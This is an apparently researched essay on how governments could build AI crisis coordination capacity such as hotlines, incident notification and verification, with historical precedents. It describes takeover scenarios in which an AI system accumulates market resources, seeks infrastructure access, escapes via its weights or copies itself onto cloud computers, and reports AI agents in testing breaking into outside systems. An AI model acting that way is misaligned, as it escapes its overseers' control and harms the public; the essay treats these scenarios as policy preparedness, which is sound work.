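# Building international coordination capacity before an AI crisis

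## What is international coordination capacity, and which AI crises is it meant for?

International coordination capacity for AI crises is the people, procedures, equipment and tested methods that let states act together when an advanced AI system causes or threatens serious harm. Examples include a telephone line between two capitals for news of a runaway system, a common format for reporting AI accidents, and a way for one country to check what another runs in its data centres. Some of these tools need years of work before anyone can rely on them, so governments would have to start building them while they still disagree about which AI catastrophe is likely, or whether any is.

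The disagreement is more about how to rank the dangers than about which ones to list. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes China, the European Union and the United States as independently reaching similar conclusions about the kinds of catastrophic risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI systems, sophisticated cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of human behaviour. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports on the priorities in more than 1,500 written submissions made before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. In UN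 usage, capacity-building roughly means helping countries gain the skills and infrastructure to take part in AI. The ranking doesn't show what each government expects to happen, but forecasts differ too. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert timelines for AI differ by orders of magnitude.

Governments usually rank possible emergencies by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. Mengesha and colleagues think this works badly for AI. They point out that the British government's security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those judged less likely than once in 100,000 years. Planners can also predict the right type of emergency but miss important features of it. An influenza pandemic topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not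 account for transmission by people without symptoms, which is how COVID-19 spread.

Waiting for better evidence is also risky. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel on AI concluded in its first report that clear evidence may come too late to act on. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that methods for checking compliance take substantial time to test and implement, and that states which start only after a catastrophe may not have that time. Some of the steps must be done in sequence, so extra money cannot speed them up much. A capacity's lead time is the interval between starting to build it and being able to rely on it.

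### Capacity and agreement

A state with international coordination capacity would have the three elements that Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found in nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and critical infrastructure: a commitment in advance to notify and coordinate, procedures that work across organisations, and standing venues where the parties can form a shared picture of events. The International Health Regulations oblige states to report signs of an outbreak within fixed times. The International Atomic Energy Agency maintains a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents, so that states don't have to argue about terms during an emergency. Mengesha writes mainly about the safety policies of AI companies, but these examples come from relations between states and carry over easily to international coordination on AI.

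A treaty settles what governments will do together, while coordination capacity makes them able to do it. Suppose two governments sign a treaty that bars AI training runs above a certain size. If neither has inspectors, instruments or a tested method for detecting a forbidden run, they have very little capacity to carry it out. In a similar case from November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) By itself, the understanding gives neither side any means of seeing whether the other complies.

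Governments can also set up a way to communicate without agreeing on what they would do in a crisis. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 did not settle how either leader would act, but leaders still used it, as *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) recounts. The hotline did require some agreement, because the two governments had to sign something to get it. But that agreement concerned means of communication, so they could sign it while disagreeing about almost everything they might discuss over the line.

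Much of the appeal of coordination capacity is that it can be built without a new treaty. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a research paper from the London institute Chatham House, contrasts treaties, which need diplomatic agreement, with tools that an international organisation can deploy on its own authority once a crisis touches its mandate. A similar proposal in the legal magazine Just Security is for AI incident notification agreements that need no new treaty body, which it contrasts with the decade or so that states took to set up the International Atomic Energy Agency. Mengesha suggests that transparency about intended responses may achieve much of the coordination even without any legal commitment.

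That suggestion draws on experiments on climate cooperation, in which players can avert a shared disaster if together they pay in enough money. When players do not know where the threshold for disaster lies, contributions collapse, even among those who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate, because each doubts that the others will pay. Mengesha argues that AI has the same structure, since governments and companies hold different beliefs about where intolerable risk begins and cannot see how the others would react. Disclosing their planned responses removes some of that doubt without requiring them to agree on the threshold. This is an argument by analogy from a game played for money, and a state may have good reasons, which a laboratory player lacks, to keep its crisis plans from a rival.

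Having the capacity to coordinate also does not make governments willing to use it. Two governments with excellent communications can still refuse to act, or one of them may prefer to let the other suffer. Advocates can fairly claim that willing governments will lose time if they lack procedures, and that these procedures are available sooner than a treaty. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

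### The scenarios

A fast takeover is a scenario in which AI systems gain decisive power over humans within hours to months. In Ruhl's sketch of how one might begin, a leading laboratory in a third country has trained a very advanced system, the system starts to accumulate resources on the world's stock markets and seek access to critical infrastructure, and China and the United States may have only minutes to respond together. The warning signs are technical, and the developer or a cloud company will probably see them first. They include a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) escaping to outside machines, and a developer losing control of its own system. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* puts both on a short list of conditions for immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm, because there is little time to intervene and no single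 party can see the whole path of the risk. The developer and the firms that rent out computing power must act first. Their government needs the legal authority to compel a shutdown, and if the machines are abroad, it needs a second government with the same authority and urgency.

Gradual loss of control takes years, with no single event that would give a duty officer an obvious reason to make an emergency call. People lose influence over institutions and AI systems as ministries, companies and armed forces leave more and more decisions to machines, often for sensible reasons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. The warning signs are mundane, such as officials who approve whatever the system proposes, or offices that no longer employ anyone able to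 do the work by hand. Another would be a widening gap between what AI agents can do and what humans can reliably control. The UN panel already reports such a gap, estimating that the size of the software tasks agents can handle doubles every four to seven months while control methods lag. Legislatures, regulators, courts and large employers in many countries would have to act over a long time.

In a multipolar AI conflict, several states or AI systems clash or escalate, by intent or by accident, and none of them dominates. The incident may last minutes and the crisis around it days or weeks. Ruhl imagines an American autonomous weapon that malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, so that the US military urgently wants to tell its Chinese counterpart that nobody ordered the weapon's actions. The warning signs are ambiguous by nature. An intrusion into a power grid,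 for example, could be a fault, a test gone wrong or the start of an attack. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, finds it unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. National leaders and defence officials on both sides must act at about the same time. Liao says that concrete scenarios of AI errors starting or escalating a war are still lacking, which leaves planners with little to work from.

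A single crisis can fall into more than one of these categories. In the Chatham House account, entangled crises arise where slow-moving stresses, such as gaps in governance, meet fast-moving triggers, such as a technical failure or a malicious attack. For example, years of dependence on AI could leave a state without the staff to handle a sudden emergency. Mengesha and colleagues divide the field differently, into concentration of power, loss of control, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyber threats. Where they could, they chose scenarios with clear trigger events or tangible harms, since these show when a crisis has begun. That is reasonable for planning a response, but it makes their results less applicable to a slow loss of control than to crises with a clear start.

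### The instruments

A crisis hotline is a standing link for urgent messages between governments, usually between leaders or defence officials. It lets people with the power to decide communicate quickly. In incident notification, one government sends another a factual report of an AI incident, using thresholds and formats both agreed on beforehand. In joint testing, bodies from more than one country evaluate AI models with shared methods, which gives each participant some reason to trust the findings. Verification research develops methods for checking whether a party to an agreement is keeping to it.

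These products need different preparation. A leader can use a hotline while knowing almost nothing ("this is not us, we are looking into it"), but a notification needs facts, which a company must first have reported to its own government. A notification also needs a trigger, a condition agreed in advance that obliges or permits a party to use the channel. The natural hosts for joint testing are the AI safety or security institutes, the government bodies that evaluate advanced models in Britain, the United States, Japan and elsewhere. Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected Washington and Beijing to exchange best practices for testing models before release, which would fall well short of testing a model together. Verification research is the slowest to prepare. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes pilot programmes first, then attempts by first-rate experts to defeat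 the methods, and only then manufacture and adoption. It found that most of the specific technical problems had received little or no work by early 2025.

None of these instruments stops a dangerous system. The Future Society's *AI security policy* says of the incident-reporting laws in California, New York and the EU that "reporting is not response". Someone who receives the reports must be able to contain the damage.

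All this was fairly hypothetical until 2026. That year, according to the US broadcaster VOA, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. At a summit in September, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to a White House announcement reported in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Officials now have to settle questions that scholars could leave open, starting with what counts as an incident and who will staff each end of the channel.

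### The claims in dispute

Advocates claim that coordination capacity would help in any crisis scenario. The most direct evidence is a small pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, who listed 65 abilities a government might need in an AI crisis, from containing a deployed model to acting jointly with other states, and set out to rate each against 28 scenarios. Among other questions, they asked whether the ability would help, whether anything could replace it, and whether a competent government could improvise it in time. International joint action and the mobilisation of institutions ranked at or near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. All but one of the abilities they rated generally needed preparation.

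The evidence is thin. The team did the rating themselves, covered only 13 of the 65, rated each at most twice, and say that they consider the ranking tentative. However, when they counted only measures that would change the course of the crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a deployed model qualified in 32 per cent. Coordination of that kind may help in nearly all scenarios but rarely decide the outcome.

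The opposing claim is that the capacity may become fixed on the wrong scenario. Scenario fixation is the tendency of a preparedness body to shape its staff, plans and tools around one expected crisis. It has a precedent in American emergency planning, where 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios from the mid-2000s concerned terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues say these scenarios skewed the list of capabilities that officials derived from them. An AI body founded after a summer of runaway agents could develop a similar bias, with cyber specialists on its staff and thresholds that only an intrusion can meet.

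Both claims can be true of different parts of the capacity. A trained duty officer with a tested line and a counterpart who answers can pass on news of nearly any kind. But governments could go on delegating decisions to AI for ten years without triggering a notification threshold for break-ins by AI agents.

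## Would the same bodies help in a fast takeover, a gradual loss of control and an AI conflict?

A body that coordinates between governments has several jobs, and a crisis may call for only some of them. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. A government can use this scenario to ask who would detect the event, which agency would take charge, whom that agency should consult and what legal powers it would need to stop the model. A government could be good at some of these functions and bad at others.

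*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly describes international coordination as supporting evaluation, monitoring, incident response and recovery at once. It adds that shared practices help only if they cover the actors and activities behind the hazard. Those actors and activities differ a lot between the three scenarios, so the table below rates eight functions separately for each. A function is essential if the response would probably fail without it, useful if it would improve the response, and of little use if it would barely change the outcome. The ratings are judgements, since no government has yet had to manage a full-scale case of any of the three scenarios.

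| Function | Fast takeover | Gradual loss of control | Multipolar AI conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting (noticing that something is wrong) | Essential: the chance to intervene may pass before anyone notices | Essential: no single event reveals the problem, so somebody has to follow the trends | Useful: the damage is often obvious, though its cause is not |
| Establishing facts (finding out what happened, where and to which system) | Essential: governments must know which machines to shut down | Essential: governments cannot set limits without comparable measures of how far they rely on AI | Essential: each side must be able to tell a fault from an attack |
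| Attributing (finding out who is responsible and whether they meant it) | Of little use: governments must stop the system whoever built it | Of little use: the loss results from thousands of separate decisions | Essential: a government that blames the wrong party may attack it |
| Warning (telling other governments) | Essential: the machines may be abroad, where only another government can act | Of little use: the trend is mostly public, and an urgent message would not change it | Essential: the owner of a malfunctioning weapon must explain before the other side responds |
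| Deciding jointly | Useful: joint action helps, but there may be no time to agree on it | Essential: a state that cuts back alone may fall behind its rivals | Essential: neither side will hold back unless it expects the other to |
| Restraining or shutting down | Essential: nothing else stops the system | Useful: governments can take AI out of some tasks, but cannot switch off everything they depend on | Useful: each side can recall its own systems, but not the other's |
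| Checking compliance | Useful: if the crisis lasts months, states can confirm each other's shutdowns | Essential: limits must last for years among rivals who could gain by cheating | Useful: a truce is safer if both sides can check it, but armed forces resist inspection |
| Reviewing afterwards | Useful, but only if the takeover fails | Useful: there is no clear "afterwards", but regular reviews can tighten the limits | Useful: a shared account of one clash may help prevent the next |

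The most doubtful mark is probably the one for joint decisions in a fast takeover, which by definition could last anything from hours to months. Over months, governments would have time to negotiate and could hardly succeed without doing so, but within hours they would have to rely on steps they had agreed and practised beforehand. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe a "Robot Insurgency" exercise that they ran four times, in which a simulated committee of the US National Security Council had to recommend how the American government should respond. This is useful practice for one government, but practising joint decisions would require at least one other government to take part.

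### What all three scenarios need

Establishing facts is the only function that is essential in all three scenarios. Governments might need to know where a runaway system is located in a fast takeover, what share of decisions a ministry leaves to machines in a gradual loss of control, or why a drone crossed a border in an AI conflict. Two governments with different accounts of the facts will struggle to agree on anything else.

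To establish those facts, they need people who understand the technology. Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* finds that the existing lines between Washington and Beijing lack the expertise to describe an AI incident, judge its significance and avoid misreading it. It suggests pairing diplomats with specialists. The U.S. State Department could lead with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with leading AI developers. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, also told VOA that a notification system would probably need dedicated technical staff.

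The same people could be useful outside an emergency. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from publicly available information, recommends teams that combine investigators with AI specialists. It proposes building these teams through joint exercises and staff exchanges, so that detection works under more than one model of the threat. A specialist who can recognise a runaway agent in a server log won't necessarily know how a ministry has come to depend on AI, but could learn this faster than a diplomat new to the subject.

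Governments also need agreed definitions, and these are harder to share across scenarios. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions in which criminals exploited FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, to launch large-scale cyberattacks. A dominant question in the discussions was when such attacks stop being a routine problem and become a national crisis. Rival governments are unlikely to settle this during a real attack if officials from friendly countries find it difficult in an exercise.

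Definitions matter because triggers for action depend on them. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, then tested them on ten documented incidents. They found that even a well-drafted trigger will have a blind spot unless somebody holds the relevant data and the parties have defined what they are looking for.

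The criteria worked reliably for sudden, severe incidents in which AI had a clear role, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign. Harm that continues at a low level across a large population was much harder to handle, because it always meets the conditions for international concern. Governments then have to either keep an alarm in place permanently, in which case it soon loses its meaning, or not raise one at all. Existing measurements of such harm also overlap in ways that prevent them from being added together. OpenAI has estimated how many of its users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic has measured the potential of conversations to disempower users.

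The criteria also excluded a case in which armed forces had reportedly used AI to select targets, because the framework follows existing rules in exempting military uses. The same definitions therefore covered discrete incidents, were hard to apply to slow harm and left out part of the conflict scenario. The sample was only ten incidents, none of them close to a takeover, but rules built around single events would be expected to produce this pattern.

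One of their design choices does carry over between scenarios. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of the criteria because officials can rarely determine it early. They point to the International Health Regulations, which apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. If AI notifications worked the same way, a government could report a dangerous system before deciding whether it faced an accident, an attack or the start of a takeover.

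### What only one scenario needs

Attribution is essential only in a conflict. Karson and Koh would exclude both attribution and the exchange of intelligence from their proposed channel, and would leave clearly hostile acts by states to other mechanisms. This probably makes the channel easier to agree on. But if one government used the channel after a clash to explain that its weapon had malfunctioned, the other would have to decide from its own intelligence whether to believe this. Technical data from AI companies may not settle the question. Gomez and colleagues describe a cluster of Russian influence campaigns that national intelligence, journalism and independent audits uncovered, and they argue that even complete data-sharing among AI developers would not have revealed it.

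The scenarios can also overlap. One country may mistake a runaway system in another for an attack, and attribution then becomes urgent in a takeover as well.

Responding to a fast takeover depends most on being able to shut systems down. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, the only abilities unique to the existential scenarios were those for containing computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend building such tools in advance, including shutdown protocols, circuit breakers and ways to distribute software patches. These tools have limits too. In the second round of the RAND exercises, the organisers introduced a freely downloadable competing model with the same abilities and few safety constraints. The government's leverage over the first developer was then no longer much help. That leverage had already been awkward to use, because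 the government had publicly funded the company and would have had to admit its own failure.

Checking compliance matters most in a gradual loss of control, where rivals would have to keep to limits for years. But current research on verification focuses on large-scale computing. The methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, for example, cover the use of thousands of AI chips over several months. They could eventually help to show what a large data centre trained or ran, but not whether officials ever reject the recommendations of an AI system running there.

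A single body could in principle perform all eight functions, but the proposals closest to being set up are much narrower. Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response, and they exclude slow-onset problems. Their channel would therefore apply to a fast takeover and to accidental clashes between states, but not to gradual loss of control or open hostility. A narrow remit is sensible for a channel that must work at short notice, but it weakens the claim that the channel is useful whatever happens.

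### The argument for building now

Advocates of early preparation think that coordination capacity is cheap, takes a long time to build and would be useful in many scenarios. Karson and Koh describe a voluntary notification channel as "among the lowest-cost instruments available to either government". It would impose no enforceable commitments and give neither side a special advantage. Chatham House argues that governments can draft crisis frameworks without spending much at first, and postpone decisions on enforcement, the division of costs and limits on sovereignty until the frameworks are due to enter into force. Some crisis arrangements already exist, and the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial regulators from major economies, could extend its own to cover shocks caused by AI.

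The argument about time is partly a reply to people who would rather fix domestic systems first. Karson and Koh concede that neither country has a well-developed system for collecting AI incident reports, and that poor information at home could cause confusion abroad. They still want to start work on the channel, because AI risks are advancing quickly and domestic systems may take too long to mature. Mengesha makes a related point about the nuclear and health regimes, in which governments built trust and compatible procedures over decades and could learn from their mistakes. With AI, the mistakes may be too severe and the time to respond too short for governments to learn this way.

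The clearest claim that the same preparations would help in many futures is in the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading AI scientists. The statement calls on states to agree on preparations for advanced AI "regardless of their development timescale", including incident reporting, contingency plans and research on verification. Ruhl similarly proposes one hotline for both a malfunctioning weapon and a runaway civilian system. A government may want this hotline even if it can't say which of the two is more likely.

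I think these arguments are good, but they don't all apply to the same things. A telephone line and a reporting template are cheap, while the power to shut down a foreign data centre's systems, or a reliable way to check what it runs, is expensive. The cheap parts may be worth little without the expensive ones. Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 abilities in their pilot and found that some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of them. They warn that a government with only some of these abilities may effectively have none.

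The team's method may also overstate how useful coordination is. When they rated an ability, they assumed that whatever was needed for the next step was already in place. Warning usually comes before containment, so they would have rated it as though somebody could act on the warning.

Keeping a body useful also takes more resources than setting it up. Mengesha notes that live indicators need steady funding, careful data collection and specialist analysts. Without these, they become periodic check-ins that give no early warning. False alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards. Staff assigned to this work are also unavailable for other work. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that the European Commission's AI Office and the national safety institutes must divide limited resources among several areas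 of risk.

### Good in every scenario, or good on average

A capacity is good in every scenario if it leaves the world better off in each one, even after counting its downsides. A government can then build it without estimating how likely each scenario is. A capacity is good on average if its gains in some scenarios outweigh its losses in others, weighted by likelihood. This is a weaker claim, and people who disagree about the likelihoods may disagree about whether it is true.

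Mengesha and colleagues call an ability "no-regret" if it is useful in every future and never backfires. But they measure the share of scenarios in which the ability is at least partly effective and has no severe side effects, so international joint action can rank near the top and still fail in some scenarios. The method also doesn't remove probabilities completely. The team give every scenario equal weight, and they acknowledge that the choice of scenarios then acts as a hidden weighting. Most of their scenarios fit a world of rapid AI progress better than one of slow progress.

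Suppose, using invented numbers, a government is considering a crisis body that would be very valuable in an AI conflict and slightly valuable in a fast takeover or a gradual loss of control. The body costs 1 unit whatever happens. If the real danger turns out to be a gradual loss of control, it also does 3 units of harm by drawing attention and staff to the wrong problem.

| Invented values | Fast takeover | Gradual loss of control | Multipolar AI conflict |
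|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of being ready | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Cost | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harm from misplaced focus | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Net value | +1 | −3 | +9 |

If the probabilities are 0.2 for a fast takeover, 0.5 for a gradual loss and 0.3 for a conflict, the expected net value is:

(0.2 × 1) + (0.5 × −3) + (0.3 × 9) = +1.4

The body is worth building on average, even though it does damage in the most likely scenario. Now suppose that the probabilities are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1:

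(0.1 × 1) + (0.8 × −3) + (0.1 × 9) = −1.4

With these probabilities, the government should not build the body. Its net value in the gradual case is −3, entirely because of the harm from misplaced focus. If that harm were zero, the total would rise to +1.0. Whether the body is worthwhile on average therefore depends heavily on the size of the harm. It remains worthwhile until the harm reaches 5.8 with the first set of probabilities, but only until 1.25 with the second.

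With the second set of probabilities, a low cost would not be enough to justify the body, because its expected value would be −0.4 even if it were free. A low cost is more helpful against the objection that none of the three scenarios may happen, a possibility the example ignores. If the body did no harm in a world without a crisis, then with the first set of probabilities, a cost of 1 would be justified only if there were at least about a 42 per cent chance that one of the three occurs. At a cost of 0.1, a chance of about 4 per cent would be enough.

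The size of the harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. If no government was going to work on gradual loss of control, a crisis body displaces nothing, and the harm is close to zero unless the body makes leaders complacent. If the body takes its analysts from a safety institute that was already studying gradual loss of control, the harm could be considerable. The pilot's ratings help little here, because the scale for side effects measures the direct harm from a government's action and has no obvious place for work that the action displaces. A government could reduce the harm by giving the crisis body its own staff and budget, though this would cost more.

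## Do international bodies get built before crises or only after them?

The case for building international bodies early is of little practical use if governments never do it. Many people who study politics would expect governments to wait, because leaders rarely spend money or accept limits on their freedom until a disaster shows them why they should. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, agreed on their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis. If international bodies are always created only after crises, advocates of preparing for an AI crisis would do better to draft plans and wait for a shock than to lobby for new institutions now.

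### Why a shock might be necessary

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three processes in Washington that run largely independently. Officials come to see some condition as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and the political mood shifts with elections and campaigns. A policy window opens when the three come together, and people who have been waiting with a proposal hurry to attach it to the problem. The window usually closes soon, because attention moves on or the people in power change.

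In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied one kind of event that can open a policy window, the focusing event, which is sudden, rare and harmful, and which policymakers and the public learn about at almost the same time. Among his American cases, earthquakes led to more discussion of how to reduce future damage than hurricanes did, partly because scientists and engineers had organised themselves and had proposals to push. On this account, a shock does little to change policy unless somebody has prepared for it.

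Both authors wrote mainly about domestic politics. Internationally, a shock may also lead a government to blame a rival state, which makes cooperation harder.

### Bodies that followed a disaster

The *Titanic* sank in April 1912, and in January 1914 delegates in London signed the first international convention on safety at sea. It required lifeboat places for everyone on board, set rules for ships' radio and provided for an ice patrol in the North Atlantic. Shipbuilders already knew how to fit more lifeboats, and many ships already carried radio, so the disaster mainly changed what governments were willing to demand. The convention was due to take effect in July 1915, but the First World War began before then and it never entered into force, though some countries applied parts of it on their own. Its successor, signed in 1929, entered into force in 1933.

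Another standard example is the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries founded in April 2009, after the 2008 financial crisis, by giving an existing body more members and a broader mandate, according to the Bank for International Settlements' press release *Financial Stability Forum re-established as the Financial Stability Board* (2009). Bundesbank's *Financial Stability Board (FSB)* says the G7 countries had set up that body, the Financial Stability Forum, in February 1999 on proposals by Hans Tietmeyer, then president of Germany's central bank. The Banque de France traces the Forum to the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and the troubles of an American hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management.

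The 2008 crisis therefore enlarged a body that an earlier crisis had created. The enlargement also took time. According to the FSB's own history, the G20 endorsed the FSB's charter in September 2009 and was still asking for an "enduring organisational basis" in November 2011. The Forum had existed for more than eight years when the crisis began, which shows that having a body in place is not enough.

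### The asteroid warning network

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which NASA coordinates, links observatories and research centres around the world. A UN committee endorsed the recommendations behind it in 2013. The network was set up after two alarms, though governments had not suffered a catastrophe on the scale it is meant for. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, mentions both alarms. In 2004, astronomers briefly gave the asteroid Apophis a 2.7 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. In 2013, a meteor about 20 metres across exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, and injured more than 1,500 people.

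Under its rules, the network must warn of any object more than 10 metres across with a greater than 1 per cent chance of impact. This threshold appeared in a UN document by 2017 and first mattered in practice eight years later. On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile detected the asteroid 2024 YR4. Observers in Arizona, Australia and Japan, including an independent astronomer with a 26-centimetre telescope, confirmed it within hours. One American and two European centres separately calculated a roughly 0.05 per cent chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032.

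The chance of impact usually falls as astronomers collect more observations, but this time it rose. By 27 January 2025, all three centres put it above 1 per cent. Two days later, the network sent its first formal notification outside an exercise, to the UN's Office for Outer Space Affairs and a group of space agencies that plans missions against asteroids. The notification, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), gave a probability of 1.3 per cent, a likely size of 40 to 90 metres and a corridor of possible impact sites from the eastern Pacific to South Asia. It also warned that the probability, though more likely to fall, might climb to "a couple tens of percent" before the asteroid faded from view. The UN office told member states the next day.

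On 4 February, the network's steering committee decided to notify governments again if the probability of impact rose above 10 per cent, fell below 1 per cent, or was still above 1 per cent when observations ended around April (IAWN, 2025). The space agencies met the next day and decided it was too early to recommend a mission. The probability peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February. By 24 February it had fallen to 0.004 per cent, and IAWN (2025) issued the all-clear that day.

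While this was happening, wildfires destroyed the homes of 150 people who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and forced the lab to shut down a server. A new American administration took office nine days before the notice went out, and its officials did not know the notification rules. But staff didn't have to persuade anyone that it was time to warn other countries, because they could follow written thresholds and existing contact lists.

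AI would be a harder case than an asteroid. Nobody owns an asteroid or gains by hiding one, anyone with a good telescope can check the data, and the possible impact was almost eight years away. The episode also tested only the warning, since no government had to pay for a deflection mission.

### The Y2K centre and the swap lines

In September 1998, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to share information about missile launches. This agreement also followed a scare. In January 1995, a Russian radar station mistook a research rocket launched from Norway for a possible nuclear strike, and the alert reached Yeltsin (Clinton Presidential Library, *Joint Data Exchange Center and Shared Early Warnings*). The two presidents planned a permanent joint centre in Russia, but builders could not finish it before the end of 1999. American officials worried that the millennium bug, a flaw in the way many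 computers stored dates, might cause a false alarm in Russia's warning system on 1 January 2000. By late February 1999, Russia had accepted an American proposal for a temporary centre in Colorado (Garamone, 1999, *Russia, U.S. to Set Up Joint Early Warning Center*).

NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia nearly ended the project that spring. Russia withdrew and returned only after considerable American prodding, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions*. Russia also backed away from an earlier proposal to receive American officers in Moscow. The two defence ministers signed an agreement on 13 September, when officials expected the centre to cost about $8 million, according to Government Executive's *U.S., Russia agree to form Y2K early warning center* (1999). Scoblic reported in *Departments of Defense, Energy Open Centers in Russia* that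 staff completed testing in late November. Round-the-clock monitoring began on 30 December, 108 days after the ministers signed.

The Los Angeles Times article *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000) describes crews of three American officers, three Russian officers and two American translators at a centre in Colorado. They worked with data from the North American air defence command and had a secure telephone line to Moscow. If they saw a launch, they could share only seven facts, such as the time, the direction and whether there was one missile or several. Russia would not contribute electronic data from its own warning system. The crews saw Russian forces fire three short-range Scud missiles into Chechnya, but nothing that could have been mistaken for an attack on either country. The centre opened on time, but because there was no false alarm, nobody learned whether Moscow would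 have believed its officers' reports.

Everyone knew in advance when the Y2K problem would occur, which is true of few crises and not of an AI crisis. A known deadline can help push officials to act before a shock, because they will have to explain themselves if they miss it.

The swap lines that central banks used in the financial crisis were mostly new agreements, but the legal powers and the staff who knew how to use them were already in place. In a swap line, one central bank supplies its currency to another in exchange for the other's currency, and the second bank lends what it receives to commercial banks at home. The US Federal Reserve had used these lines since 1962 but let most of them lapse in 1998. It briefly opened some again after the attacks of September 2001. European banks began to run short of dollars in 2007, and about four months later, in December, the Federal Reserve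 set up lines with the European Central Bank and the Swiss National Bank. By the end of October 2008, fourteen foreign central banks had one.

### The centre that never opened

The permanent missile centre, called the Joint Data Exchange Center, had the same two sponsors as the temporary one and much the same purpose. Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed the agreement for it in Moscow on 4 June 2000, and the parties intended to start work there 365 days later. The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) even gives the centre's street address and the format for writing down a launch time.

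However, the negotiators postponed two questions. Under Article 9, the parties would decide on taxes and customs duties only after settling the centre's design. Under Article 15, later agreements would settle liability for damage, and only design work could proceed until those agreements were in force. A dispute over who would pay for an accident could therefore block construction indefinitely.

Both questions turned into disputes. Fox News reported in 2001 that Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on the equipment it brought in and to accept liability for the construction. American officials feared setting a precedent for other projects. In Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold*, Admiral James Ellis also names cost-sharing as unresolved, even though the memorandum had divided the costs equally. The George W. Bush administration had also put the agreement under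 review. When Bush and Putin first met in June 2001, the building stood abandoned on an overgrown lot, according to Steinbruner's *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance*.

Disputes over taxes and liability can't fully explain why the centre wasn't built. In autumn 2006, the two governments settled similar disputes over another joint project, and American officials hoped to use the settlement as a model. In April 2007, two Russian officials linked the centre's fate to an American plan to station ten missile interceptors in Poland, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle*. The memorandum's initial ten-year term ended in June 2010 with the centre still unbuilt. That month, Charnysh (2010) blamed liability and taxes in *Benefits of US-Russian Missile Defense Cooperation*, though she reported new efforts to revive the centre.

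Legal details may have stopped the project, and the quarrel over missile defence may have left neither president with much reason to rescue it. Demand for the centre may also have been weak. Geoffrey Forden of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in 2001 that Russian officers would not rely on American information during a period of tension, and that Washington should help Russia repair its own warning system instead. The temporary centre avoided several of these obstacles. It was on an American base, so nobody had to negotiate Russian taxes on American equipment, and it had to open on time to be of any use.

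### The cases compared

| Case | Date of crisis | Date of agreement | Date of working capacity | What existed on the day of the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety at sea | April 1912 | January 1914 | 1933 for a convention in force, with some national measures earlier | Ships' radio and national lifeboat rules |
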